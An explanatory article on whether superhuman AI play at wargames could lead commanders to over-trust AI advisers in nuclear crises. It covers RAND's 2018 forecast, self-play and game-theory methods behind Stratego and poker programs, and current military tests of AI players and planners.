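# AI in military wargames and nuclear crisis advice: could superhuman play reduce reliance on human judgement?

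## What is the claim about AI, wargames and nuclear crises?

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and those decisions change what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and think about wars that nobody has yet fought, including nuclear war. AI programs already beat the best human players at chess, the board game Go and poker. Strategists have begun to ask whether AI could also come to play wargames better than people do, and whether a government would then listen to it in a real nuclear crisis. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, gave a cautious yes to both questions. They thought such an adviser plausible by 2040 and warned that commanders might trust it more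 than they should.

### How a wargame works

The modern wargame comes from Prussia. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules in the 1820s for representing tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw their *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame") in 1824 and introduced it to the army, and other countries soon copied it. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy unit used games to work out how German submarines were attacking Allied convoys. Players acting as escort commanders saw the board through a screen that limited their view to match a real captain's information, and the submarines' tracks were hidden from them. The games suggested, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships for cover.

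According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame has three elements. People make decisions, something resists them (such as an opposing team, a shortage of supplies or missing information), and they then see the results and have to respond. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook calls the exercise computer-assisted or simulation-assisted analysis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, take much the same view and describe wargames as structured settings for drawing out and examining human judgement. An AI could still play one side against human players. But in some of the best-known research on AI and nuclear crises, AI models play one another, and many professional wargamers would not call that a wargame.

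Wargames can be used for training or research. Following Francis McHugh, who wrote on the subject for the US Naval War College in 1966, the UK Ministry of Defence says that a game can give commanders decision-making experience or decision-making information, and that designers do better to aim for one of them. The two purposes can overlap, as they did in the Royal Navy unit, which used its games both to analyse submarine tactics and to train officers about to start escort duty. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), which works on air power for NATO, complains that the alliance's targeting specialists still treat wargaming mainly as a training event, when it could also serve as a repeatable research method.

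This difference matters for the claim about AI. A machine that beats every officer who plays it may be an excellent practice opponent whether or not it understands real wars, but an adviser has to supply information that holds outside the game. Governments do sometimes use games for such information. On 2 August 1990, the day of the Iraqi attack that began the first Gulf War, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, the designer of a commercial board game called *Gulf Strike*, for a wargame of the situation. The request came at ten in the morning, and play began by three that afternoon. Another game designer, James Dunnigan, later said that the results were the basis for much of Washington's decision-making that month.

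A game also has stages, and Geist and Lohn limit their claim to some of them. In a game about a confrontation between India and Pakistan, for example, the designers first write a scenario that sets out where the forces stand, what each side wants and how the crisis began. Each team then plans and submits its moves for the turn, such as a blockade or a warning to the other capital. Adjudication follows, which means deciding the outcome of those moves. The teams hear the results, and the next turn starts from there. After the last turn, the players review the game together and explain their choices. Panda and Reddie call this debrief essential because a game's value lies in how and why players decided, as well as in what they decided.

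Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules, tables or a computer model settle every outcome. Under free adjudication, an umpire decides outcomes using professional judgement and experience. In semi-rigid games, the umpire starts from the rules but can overrule them. In some discussion-based games, the players and umpires agree on what would probably happen.

The idea of superhuman play makes more sense in some of these games than in others. Superhuman play means reliably beating the best human players of a particular game, under that game's rules and scoring. In a rigid game about finding and sinking ships, anyone can check whether a program does this. In a free game about a diplomatic standoff, there may be no score, so somebody would have to decide what counts as good play before calling any of it superhuman. Much of the help AI could give wouldn't require it to beat anyone. Panda and Reddie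 propose using AI models to draft scenarios, suggest an adversary's likely responses, help umpires judge unusual moves and sort through hundreds of pages of debriefing notes.

### Four terms from nuclear strategy

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises people who keep the formal power to decide. In the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American project of the late 1980s, software would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for striking the Soviet Union's mobile missile launchers, and human bomber crews would have carried out the plans.

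An escalation ladder is a list of moves in a conflict, ordered by severity from protest to all-out nuclear war. Strategists use it to discuss how far a given act would escalate the conflict. In one of RAND's scenarios, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, to persuade India to withdraw an invading force. This is high on the ladder, but below more severe moves such as all-out nuclear war.

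Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first or escalating. Geist and Lohn point to the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. Leaders in such a crisis are under heavy pressure not to back down, and when they move nuclear forces to signal resolve, they raise the chance of unintended escalation. They think a threat of huge automatic retaliation, which works well against a surprise attack, would be disastrous in such a crisis.

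Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which a state receives warning of an attack, directs its nuclear forces and restrains them. In 1983 the warning part of the Soviet system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that was not happening. An AI adviser would be placed between the incoming reports and the people who decide.

### What Geist and Lohn claimed

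RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 to look ahead to 2040. On 1 May, in Santa Monica, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked through four possible conflicts among nuclear powers and asked which uses of AI might interest the states involved. On 25 May, in San Francisco, 19 people met, of whom seven described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. They disagreed about an AI adviser. Some wanted strictly human control of strategic nuclear decisions, while others called that unrealistic. On 9 June, in Arlington, Virginia, 15 participants, including staff from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department, discussed how policy could be used to address the problems raised at the earlier meetings.

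All of this comes from discussions among anonymous experts. RAND ran no experiment on how commanders treat advice. The passage about wargames is best read as an informed forecast by Geist, who trained as a historian of Russia, and Lohn, who trained as an engineer, after they listened to others argue.

Geist and Lohn start their forecast from AI's progress in games. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, had defeated the world champion at Go, where players take turns and every legal move is clearly defined. DeepMind was by then working on StarCraft, a computer game with logistics, infrastructure and a range of strategies that is hard to specify. Geist and Lohn stress that both games are far simpler than nuclear war, but they think it is not unreasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI might play "aspects or stages of military wargames or exercises at superhuman levels". They do not name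 the stages. They think that once an AI has shown this ability, people making command decisions will probably treat its suggestions as equal to or better than those of human advisers, which they call "potentially unjustified trust".

The hope behind the forecast is old. Geist and Lohn recount that in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested work on chess-playing computers would soon lead to machines that made strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

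The claim is about AI that advises people, and it does not require a machine that can launch weapons. American and Soviet officials both disliked the idea of handing launch decisions to computers, and Geist and Lohn think it unlikely that the United States will put its launchers or command systems under autonomous control. The Soviet Union came closest. It reportedly considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which would have fired the surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership after a first strike, but seems to have preferred a version called Perimetr, which passes launch authority to field commanders and so keeps a human involved in the decision. In *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), its announcement of the paper, RAND also described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and said the danger lay in AI that encourages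 people to take enormous risks. Even a strictly kept rule that only a person may order a launch therefore does not meet this worry, because that person may be acting on the machine's advice.

### The premises

The argument has four steps, and each of them can fail without the others.

1. By 2040 an AI will outplay the best people at some stages of wargames.
2. Commanders will then rate its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's.
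3. Skill at the game may not carry over to a real crisis.
4. Commanders may therefore trust the adviser more than the evidence warrants.

The first step in the argument is about machines, and in 2018 it was supported by a series of AI successes in increasingly complicated games. Those successes are decent evidence for games that have rules and a score, but much weaker for games that an umpire decides by judgement.

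Geist and Lohn had less evidence for the second, which is about people. They observe that Americans already let AI choose their driving routes, arrange their schedules and answer simple e-mails, and they fear that these successes will lead people to trust AI in nuclear matters without good reason. Some workshop participants were sure that nobody would let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with it. Younger participants seemed more open to the idea, which would mean that the commanders of 2040 will be more willing to let a computer influence such decisions than those of 2017, but Geist and Lohn call this observation anecdotal.

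It is hard to tell whether an AI's skill in games would carry over to nuclear war, because there has never been a nuclear exchange for it to learn from. The only use of nuclear weapons in war was against Japan in 1945. Simulations and wargames might fill part of the gap. Geist and Lohn fairly add that the same lack of experience limits human learning and judgement.

That concession complicates the last step, because if human advisers have never been through a nuclear war either, a commander who ranks the machine equal to them is not obviously making a mistake. But commanders would not be justified in carrying their confidence over from games the program won to a situation where neither it nor anyone else has a record. Their trust might turn out to be deserved, but they could not have known that from the games alone.

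### The opposite possibility and the three camps

Geist and Lohn also suggest that an adviser that had proved effective could make nuclear war less likely by reducing human error, and they even imagine a state sharing its adviser with the adversary. They think that over a long enough period such systems would still make mistakes, but fewer than people do. The workshop participants, however, expected the greatest danger just after the systems were introduced. In a commentary published the same spring, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that AI able to navigate a conflict well was far off, but they expected countries to feel tempted to build machines that could "sit" at the table as strategists.

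The claim depends heavily on what "proved" means. With no nuclear wars to test against, a record in wargames is one of the few kinds of proof anyone could offer, and the third premise casts doubt on whether such a record is good evidence of how an AI would perform in a real crisis. The hopeful case and the worrying one may therefore look alike to a commander, because in both the AI has beaten every human it played.

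Geist and Lohn divided the workshop participants roughly into three camps. Complacents think that nuclear war is too complex, and the data too limited, for AI to change much. Alarmists think that AI will dangerously upset the present balance, and some of them would never entrust any part of nuclear decision-making to an algorithm. Subversionists focus on how an adversary could trick or corrupt the system, which could make things either safer or more dangerous.

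The camps dispute different parts of the argument. Complacents doubt that a capable adviser will exist by 2040, because they suspect that a computer could interpret a nuclear escalation better than people only if it were better at thinking in general. Alarmists can accept that the machine wins and still reject its advice. A few had worked on earlier algorithms of this kind and remembered them as inept and unable to account for the emotional and ethical side of a decision. Subversionists argue that an adviser that deserves trust in testing may stop deserving it once an enemy controls some of its inputs, a problem the four premises leave out. The workshops cannot show how common each view is among specialists. Geist and Lohn suspected that their participants cared more about AI safety than most people in their fields, and that Complacents were probably under-represented.

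## How does an AI learn to play a war game better than people?

Programs that outplay people at board and card games mostly learn through self-play, playing many games against copies of themselves. They become more likely to repeat moves that led to wins and less likely to repeat moves that led to losses. Most of these programs also search through possible future moves and use a learned estimate of who is winning. This combination works very well when both players can see the whole board, but becomes unreliable when each side hides information from the other, as armies do. Programs needed further ideas from game theory before they could beat the best people at poker and at Stratego, a board game in which two armies conceal the ranks of their pieces.

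### Self-play, evaluation and search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed after its Go program AlphaGo, is the simplest example. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it began by playing random moves, knowing only the rules of each game. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and defeated a world-champion program in each.

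AlphaZero relies on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value, which is an estimate of the final result. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.4 means that the player should win about 70% of games from that position, because 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training repeats four steps:

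1. From the current position, the program looks ahead through its own likely moves, the opponent's likely replies and so on, spending most of its effort on the lines that look best so far.
2. It cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops after some moves and uses the network's value for the position it has reached.
3. It chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends.
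4. It adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to what the search preferred, and the values come closer to the actual result.

Improving the network improves the search in the next game, which gives the network better examples to learn from. This process doesn't require human games or advice.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the same design worked for chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained for one game cannot play another well. The design was still much more general than the strongest earlier chess and shogi programs, which relied on rules of thumb written for each game. But because training has to start again for each new game, a military user should expect to retrain a program when the rules of a wargame change substantially.

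### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

In chess, the best move stays the best even if the player announces it beforehand, so the search can evaluate each position without accounting for what the opponent believes.

In poker, by contrast, a large bet on a weak hand makes money if the opponent takes it for a strong hand and folds. Whether the opponent folds depends on how often the player bets heavily on weak hands. The value of the bluff therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards, which a search that looks only forward from the actual cards will miss. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) cites Gabriele Farina, a computer scientist at MIT, as saying that frequent bluffing puts the opponent on guard, which reduces what each bluff can gain.

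In a game with hidden information, a player also has to be unpredictable. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a program can safely settle on one best move in each position of a turn-taking game with full information, but not when information is hidden. It then needs to choose among several moves at random, with the right probabilities. Game theorists find those probabilities by looking for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

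### A worked example: North or South

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, North or South, and a defender can guard only one. They choose at the same time. The attacker gains 2 for striking North unguarded, 1 for striking South unguarded, and nothing for striking a guarded target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so this is a zero-sum game.

| Attacker's gain | Defender guards North | Defender guards South |
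|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes North | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker strikes South | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the defender guards North. A strike on North then gains 2 × (1 − p) on average, and a strike on South gains 1 × p. If one of these is larger, the attacker will choose that target every time. The defender does best by making them equal:

2(1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3.

The defender guards North two times in three, and the attacker's expected gain is 2/3 wherever the strike falls.

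Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes North. A defender who guards North loses 1 × (1 − q) on average, and one who guards South loses 2 × q. Setting these equal gives 1 − q = 2q, so q = 1/3. The attacker should strike the more valuable target only one time in three, because the defender is usually guarding it. The attacker's expected gain is again 2/3.

These strategies cannot be exploited, in the sense that the attacker could not average more than 2/3 even if the defender announced that it guards North two times in three. Only the choice made on the day has to stay secret. Other ways of guarding are worse. If the defender guards North and South equally often, the attacker can strike North every time and gain 1 on average. If the defender always guards North, the attacker can strike South and gain 1 every time.

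The guarantee applies to the average result, not to each round. When both sides play this way, the attacker still strikes an unguarded North in one round out of nine and gains the full 2. An equilibrium strategy also does not take full advantage of a poor opponent. Against a defender who always guards North, an attacker who keeps to the one-in-three rule averages only 2/3, but would gain 1 per round by always striking South.

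The guarantee also depends on the payoffs being right. If North is really worth 4, the defender should guard it four times in five, which would hold the attacker to an average of 4/5. A defender who undervalues North and still guards it two times in three will lose 4/3 on average to an attacker who always strikes North, even if the algebra was correct.

The guarantee also holds only for two players with completely opposed interests. Suppose a successful strike on North also starts a wider war in which both sides lose 10. Limiting the attacker's gain is then no longer the same as limiting the defender's loss, and the two-in-three rule loses its guarantee. With three players, two could act together against the third, and equilibrium play would not necessarily protect that player.

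### Learning from regret

Simple self-play can cycle in a game like this. If the defender guards North too often, the attacker learns to strike South. The defender then learns to guard South, and the attacker goes back to North. Each side keeps learning to beat the other's latest habit, but neither settles on the right mixture of North and South.

In regret-based learning, the program works out after each round how much more it would have gained from each of the other choices. It adds these amounts to a running total for each choice, then picks among the choices with totals above zero, in proportion to those totals.

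In the first round, the attacker strikes North, which is guarded, and gains nothing. Striking South would have gained 1, so the regret is now 1 for South and 0 for North, and the attacker strikes South in the second round. This time the defender is guarding South, so the attacker gains nothing again, but striking North would have gained 2. The regrets now total 2 for North and 1 for South, so in the third round the attacker strikes North with probability 2/3.

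That is twice as often as it should. But the defender learns by the same rule. When strikes on an unguarded North become common, the defender's regret over leaving North unguarded grows, so it guards North more. The attacker's regret over not striking North then falls.

The attacker's total regret after T rounds is what it would have gained by making the best single choice every time, minus what it actually gained. Perolat and colleagues note that some algorithms keep this total below k√T, where k is a constant. The average regret per round is then below k/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In this example, the attacker's average strategy approaches striking North one time in three, though its strategy in any given round may be far from that.

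Larger games contain many decisions, so a method called counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate totals for each situation a player can be in, given what that player can see. The basic version has to store a table of all those situations. According to Perolat and colleagues, researchers have managed this for games with up to 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) situations, but Stratego is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

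### Go, poker and StarCraft

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, by four games to one, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports. Go resembles war in that players plan far ahead and compete for territory, but they take turns and see every stone, so they have no hidden forces to bluff about. Even in Go, superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes positions in which programs trained by self-play lose to relative newcomers.

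Poker added hidden information. *DeepStack* (2017) presents a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and both can see the shared cards and the bets. Whenever it has to act, DeepStack works out a new strategy for the current situation, uses it for one action and discards it. To do this, it tracks how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given its own bets so far, and what each of the opponent's possible hands would be worth. It has to plan for hands it does not hold because, if it planned only for its real cards, its bets would reveal them to the opponent.

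Early in a poker hand there are too many possible continuations to calculate, so DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate what each possible set of private cards would be worth later on. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) describes how DeepStack's developers trained the network on 10 million random poker situations that they had already solved by regret minimisation. The network does the same job as AlphaZero's value estimate, but it gives a value for every possible set of private cards instead of a single number for the position.

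Clubic also reports that another program, Libratus, beat four leading poker players in 2017, and that Pluribus later beat leading players in six-player games. The guarantee for two opposed players does not cover six-player games, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

Poker, like war, involves bluffing and hidden strength. But it has no terrain, movement or supply, and players take turns. Players also know which cards are in the deck and what a chip is worth, while a government in a crisis may be wrong about what its opponent has and how much its opponent cares about the outcome.

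StarCraft is closer to war in other ways. Both sides build an economy and an army in real time, acting at once and with only a partial view of each other. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat top human players at it, according to Perolat and colleagues. Its developers trained many versions at the same time against a changing mixture of the others, so a trick that worked only on the latest version was of limited use. AlphaStar also learned from expert play. Perolat and colleagues consider such methods hard to tune and lacking in theoretical foundations. They add that most decisions in these real-time games are quick and instinctive, which makes StarCraft a poor model of how a government deliberates slowly in a crisis. A StarCraft game also ends with a winner and has no lasting consequences for either player.

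### Stratego in 2022: DeepNash

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces: soldiers of different ranks, bombs and a flag. They then take turns to move, and each tries to capture the other's flag. A player can see where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their identities and the weaker piece leaves the board. The exception is the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, which captures the strongest, the 10, if the Spy attacks first.

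The secret set-up makes the game very hard for a computer. One side can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a poker opponent has only about a thousand possible hands. A game can last for hundreds of moves and, unlike poker, does not split into small problems that a program could solve separately.

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program, did not use search. Its network took the board and the last 40 moves as input and directly produced probabilities for the next move. To stop self-play from cycling between strategies, its developers changed the rewards during training. They started with a reference strategy and penalised the program for departing from it. The penalty for a move is η × log(current probability ÷ reference probability), where η sets how strict the rule is. With η at 0.2, raising a move's probability from the reference's 10% to 50% brings a penalty of about 0.32. The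 same amount is added to the opponent's reward, so the game remains zero-sum. These penalties make training settle on a strategy, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

These repeated steps are proven to lead to an equilibrium in simple games. In Stratego, DeepNash's developers could not measure how far it was from an equilibrium during training, because that requires finding the best possible counter-strategy, which would take too much computation. The claim that DeepNash is hard to exploit therefore depends heavily on its results against actual opponents.

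In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games over two weeks against strong human players on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and won 42. This put it third in both the annual and all-time rankings, which is expert play but not superhuman in the sense used here, since two people still ranked above it. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Most of its losses to one of them came when that program took early risks that usually fail but sometimes win. Perolat and colleagues say that some such losses might remain even with a perfect equilibrium strategy.

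DeepNash learned to do something like bluffing without being taught it. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a very weak piece, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the supposed 10 with the Spy and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent but had revealed none of its remaining ones, while the opponent had revealed most of its strongest. The network gave the position a value of 0.403, or about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won. Perolat and colleagues caution that "bluffing" and "deception" are a human observer's words for this behaviour. Training had only made the program more likely to choose moves that had led to good results.

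### Stratego in 2026: Ataraxos

Ataraxos, a program built by researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon, New York University and Stanford, overtook the best human players at Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) first described the program in November 2025, and Zewe reported its publication in the journal *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

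Ataraxos also learned by self-play, but its developers found a way to bring search back. Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) describes separate networks for setting up the pieces, moving them and estimating what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The last, the belief network, learns from how pieces have moved. A piece that the opponent has carefully protected for a dozen moves is more likely to be valuable, though this may be a bluff. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to draw a sample of plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, so it doesn't have to go through every possible one. It tries its candidate moves in each sampled arrangement and chooses according to how they turn out.

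According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), the team dealt with the problem of going in circles by letting the strategy change a lot early in training and only a little later on. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, while DeepNash played about 34 times as many.

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. According to AtaraxosAI's own match record, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program played a fixed strategy throughout, and Niemeijer knew it would not adapt. He could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. The series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to study, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de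 Stratego de la historia* (2026). Ataraxos also played about 40 games against strong players at the world championship and lost two.

Twenty games against one person is a small sample, but the margin is large. If both players had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that were not drawn, Ataraxos would have won 15 or more of them only about once in 3,900 such matches. The match also tested in practice whether an opponent could exploit a weakness in Ataraxos, since Niemeijer is a very strong player who had the time and motive to find one. It cannot rule out such a weakness, because Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to try ideas.

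Ataraxos's developers found that it uses some popular bluffs less often than people do, takes some risks that experienced players avoid and keeps pieces that people tend to sacrifice early. Similar behaviour in an AI adviser would be awkward, because both its best suggestions and its mistakes might look wrong to an experienced officer. Infobae reports that the team next wants the program to explain its decisions in terms that people can follow.

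The fall in cost may matter as much as the result. Training Ataraxos took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. The team puts the cost at less than $8,000. They estimate that it would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices to train DeepNash, which used 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for two to three months. Both estimates cover the computing for a training run and exclude salaries. Even so, a university group or a small state could now afford to train a program of this kind.

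Stratego resembles war more than Go or poker does. Players hide their forces, deploy them in secret before the first move, lose pieces by scouting, and can gain by misleading each other. But after the set-up they take turns, each knows exactly which pieces the enemy started with, and every order arrives and has the effect the rules specify. The players cannot negotiate, and neither loses anything by destroying the other. Ataraxos reached superhuman play at Stratego 15 years before Geist and Lohn's date of 2040, which makes the first step of their argument more plausible for games with fixed rules.

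### Other games, and the need for a simulator

Other results suggest that this success extends beyond Stratego. The Ataraxos team used the same approach to beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces, and to set new records for AI at Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report superhuman play at Fog of War chess, a form of chess with hidden information in which players have to think about what the opponent knows.

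Generals.io is an online game in which players build armies and fight for territory in real time, under a fog that hides the enemy. For years the leading program was Human.exe. Charles University's *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes it as about thirty handwritten plans and a model that tracked enemy armies through the fog. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a network by fairly plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with rewards only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those players still won 26% and 36% of their games, so a superhuman program can lose quite often. Armed forces are also taking an interest in such contests. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament of people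 against AI.

AI has been slower to surpass people at games that depend on communication. In 2022, an AI beat world champions at bridge, but only in a simplified version that left out the bidding, the stage when partners tell each other about their cards. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of an online league, and its creator described it as human-level.

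All the self-play programs described here also had an exact copy of the game to practise on. The Ataraxos team wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second, and Straka and colleagues built one that runs more than 40 million frames per second on a single processor. Infobae reports that the Ataraxos researchers think their method could extend to business negotiations, cybersecurity exercises and military planning if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator of the situation.

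Self-play on this scale was possible because Stratego's rules are short and complete. It would be much harder in a wargame where an umpire decides what happens. At one game a day, 163 million games would take about 450,000 years, so a computer model would have to replace the umpire during training. The program would then learn to win in the model's version of the conflict. If the model misvalued a target, or predicted that an opponent would back down when a real one would not, more self-play would only make the program better at exploiting the error.

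## How well does AI play the wargames that armed forces use?

Armed forces use AI at several stages of their wargames, from planning moves to deciding outcomes. Public evidence does not yet establish superhuman play at any of these stages. AI has come closest in narrow tactical tasks with a clear standard of success, such as planning an air strike. It has done worse at running a whole game, where officers have had to correct its mistakes. From December 2026, a US Marine Corps tournament will test an AI player against military personnel in software that armed forces use.

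### The Marine Corps tournament

Marine Corps University will run the tournament online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. According to MeriTalk (2026), people will play against an AI built by the company Strategy Robot in two scenarios, a battle between two carrier strike groups (aircraft carriers with their escorts) and one involving a drone swarm. Applications are open to American service members, defence civilians and contractors, and to personnel from allied forces. The university will select the players and prefers applicants who already know the software.

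Command Professional Edition is software that simulates military engagements from the end of the Second World War onwards. Marine Corps University lists its scale as mainly tactical and operational (battles and campaigns), although it can also handle strategic operations. The computer settles the outcomes, so this is a rigid game with a score that anyone can check. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* criticises digital wargames of this kind for covering a narrow set of military tasks and largely hiding how they reach their results. A player could therefore win by exploiting a quirk in the software without anyone noticing.

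According to an official message quoted by Harper (2026) in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, the Marine Corps' AI player "is not a scripted computer opponent" and uses game theory to adapt its plans to a thinking enemy. This is a description of how the designers intend the AI to work, not a record of how often it wins.

The scoring rule will make it hard to infer that record from the final standings. Players can face the AI many times and must complete at least five games in each scenario. The organisers will average each player's five highest scores in each scenario, then combine the two averages. Suppose, for simplicity, that a win scores 100 and a loss scores 0. A player who wins half their games can expect to average 50 in one scenario if they play it only five times. If they play it 20 times, they have a 99% chance of winning at least five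 games and so scoring a perfect 100. Even a player who wins only one game in four would have a 59% chance of a perfect score after 20 games.

This is a sensible rule for a training event because people can experiment without worrying about a bad game. But the standings could show many people with excellent scores even if the AI had beaten them in most of their games. Outsiders would need the results of every game to judge the AI's strength.

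They would also need to know which side the AI commanded, because a lopsided scenario could make an AI that always played the same side look better or worse than it is. In the Commandant's Cup, a separate tournament between people, Marine Corps University has each pair play two games at once. Each player commands one side in the first game and the other side in the second, so neither always has the stronger force.

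The tournament should be a useful test of whether people can find weaknesses in the AI, because players will have four months to try out ideas. They can also question a review tool, based on a large language model, about their past games. The program that Straka and colleagues built for the simpler war game Generals.io passed a similar test, coming first in all ten weekly standings during two months on a public ladder. If Strategy Robot's AI kept beating the best Command players for four months, playing either side, that would be good evidence of superhuman play in these two scenarios. It would not show how the AI would handle a new scenario, or one with political choices.

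### Earlier tests of AI players

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, a wargaming AI from the Chinese Academy of Sciences called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven to one in September 2017, with no human help during play. If the two sides had been evenly matched, the AI would have won at least seven of the eight games only about once in 28 such contests, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, it is unclear from the score whether the teams included China's best players.

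*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) reports that China's armed forces took AlphaGo's victory and AI's success at poker as proof that AI could work in wargames too, and have since held contests between people and machines. One of their systems, AlphaWar, is inspired by DeepMind's StarCraft program. Another, Mozi, imitates an earlier game in the Command series and is used to create and train AI players, so China and the United States are training AI on rather similar software.

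Outside observers sometimes rate these systems highly. In a Taiwanese naval journal, 張, in *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (roughly, "On changes in Chinese Communist wargaming"), warns that Prophet and another system, Battle Skull, could drastically shorten China's decision cycle and work out where Taiwan had concealed its forces. 張 is writing about a likely enemy and does not base the warning on a published match. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*, a survey from China. They point out that the two sides in a wargame have different forces and choices, that chance plays a more realistic role than in Go or StarCraft, and that decisions carry high risks. They think the leading methods still have serious limits in such games.

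Western researchers have also used commercial games to train AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes work with StarCraft II and Command: Modern Operations in which AI learned to exploit strategic flaws. In an earlier contest, AlphaDogfight, an AI beat an experienced pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat, as *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) recounts. The result is impressive, but it covers only one kind of engagement between two aircraft.

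Games with many units have proved harder. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reviews attempts to use AI to play traditional wargames, in which counters representing units move across a map of hexagons. In one attempt, AlphaZero's method reached optimal play, but only on a 10-by-10 map with two units and one type of terrain. Even then, the researchers needed handwritten rules of thumb to speed up training.

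*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as self-play programs do) had not yet surpassed people or hand-coded opponents in combat simulations that support wargaming. The recent AI victories at Stratego and Generals.io make that gap seem less likely to last, though both games have much simpler rules than Command.

### Planning: AI against human staffs

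The best measurements come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which have compared AI tools with human staffs at writing courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, planners received a list of targets and had to work out which of the available aircraft and weapons should attack each one. Freedberg reports in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and that the AI worked about 400 times faster.

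The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the machines took under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". The US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports a clear advantage in quality as well in the next experiment, DASH-3.

| Experiment | Measure | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
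| DASH-2 | Time | About 16 minutes for three plans | Under 10 seconds for recommendations |
| DASH-2 | Quality | On par with the AI | On par with people; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH-3 | Time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| DASH-3 | Share of plans judged viable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

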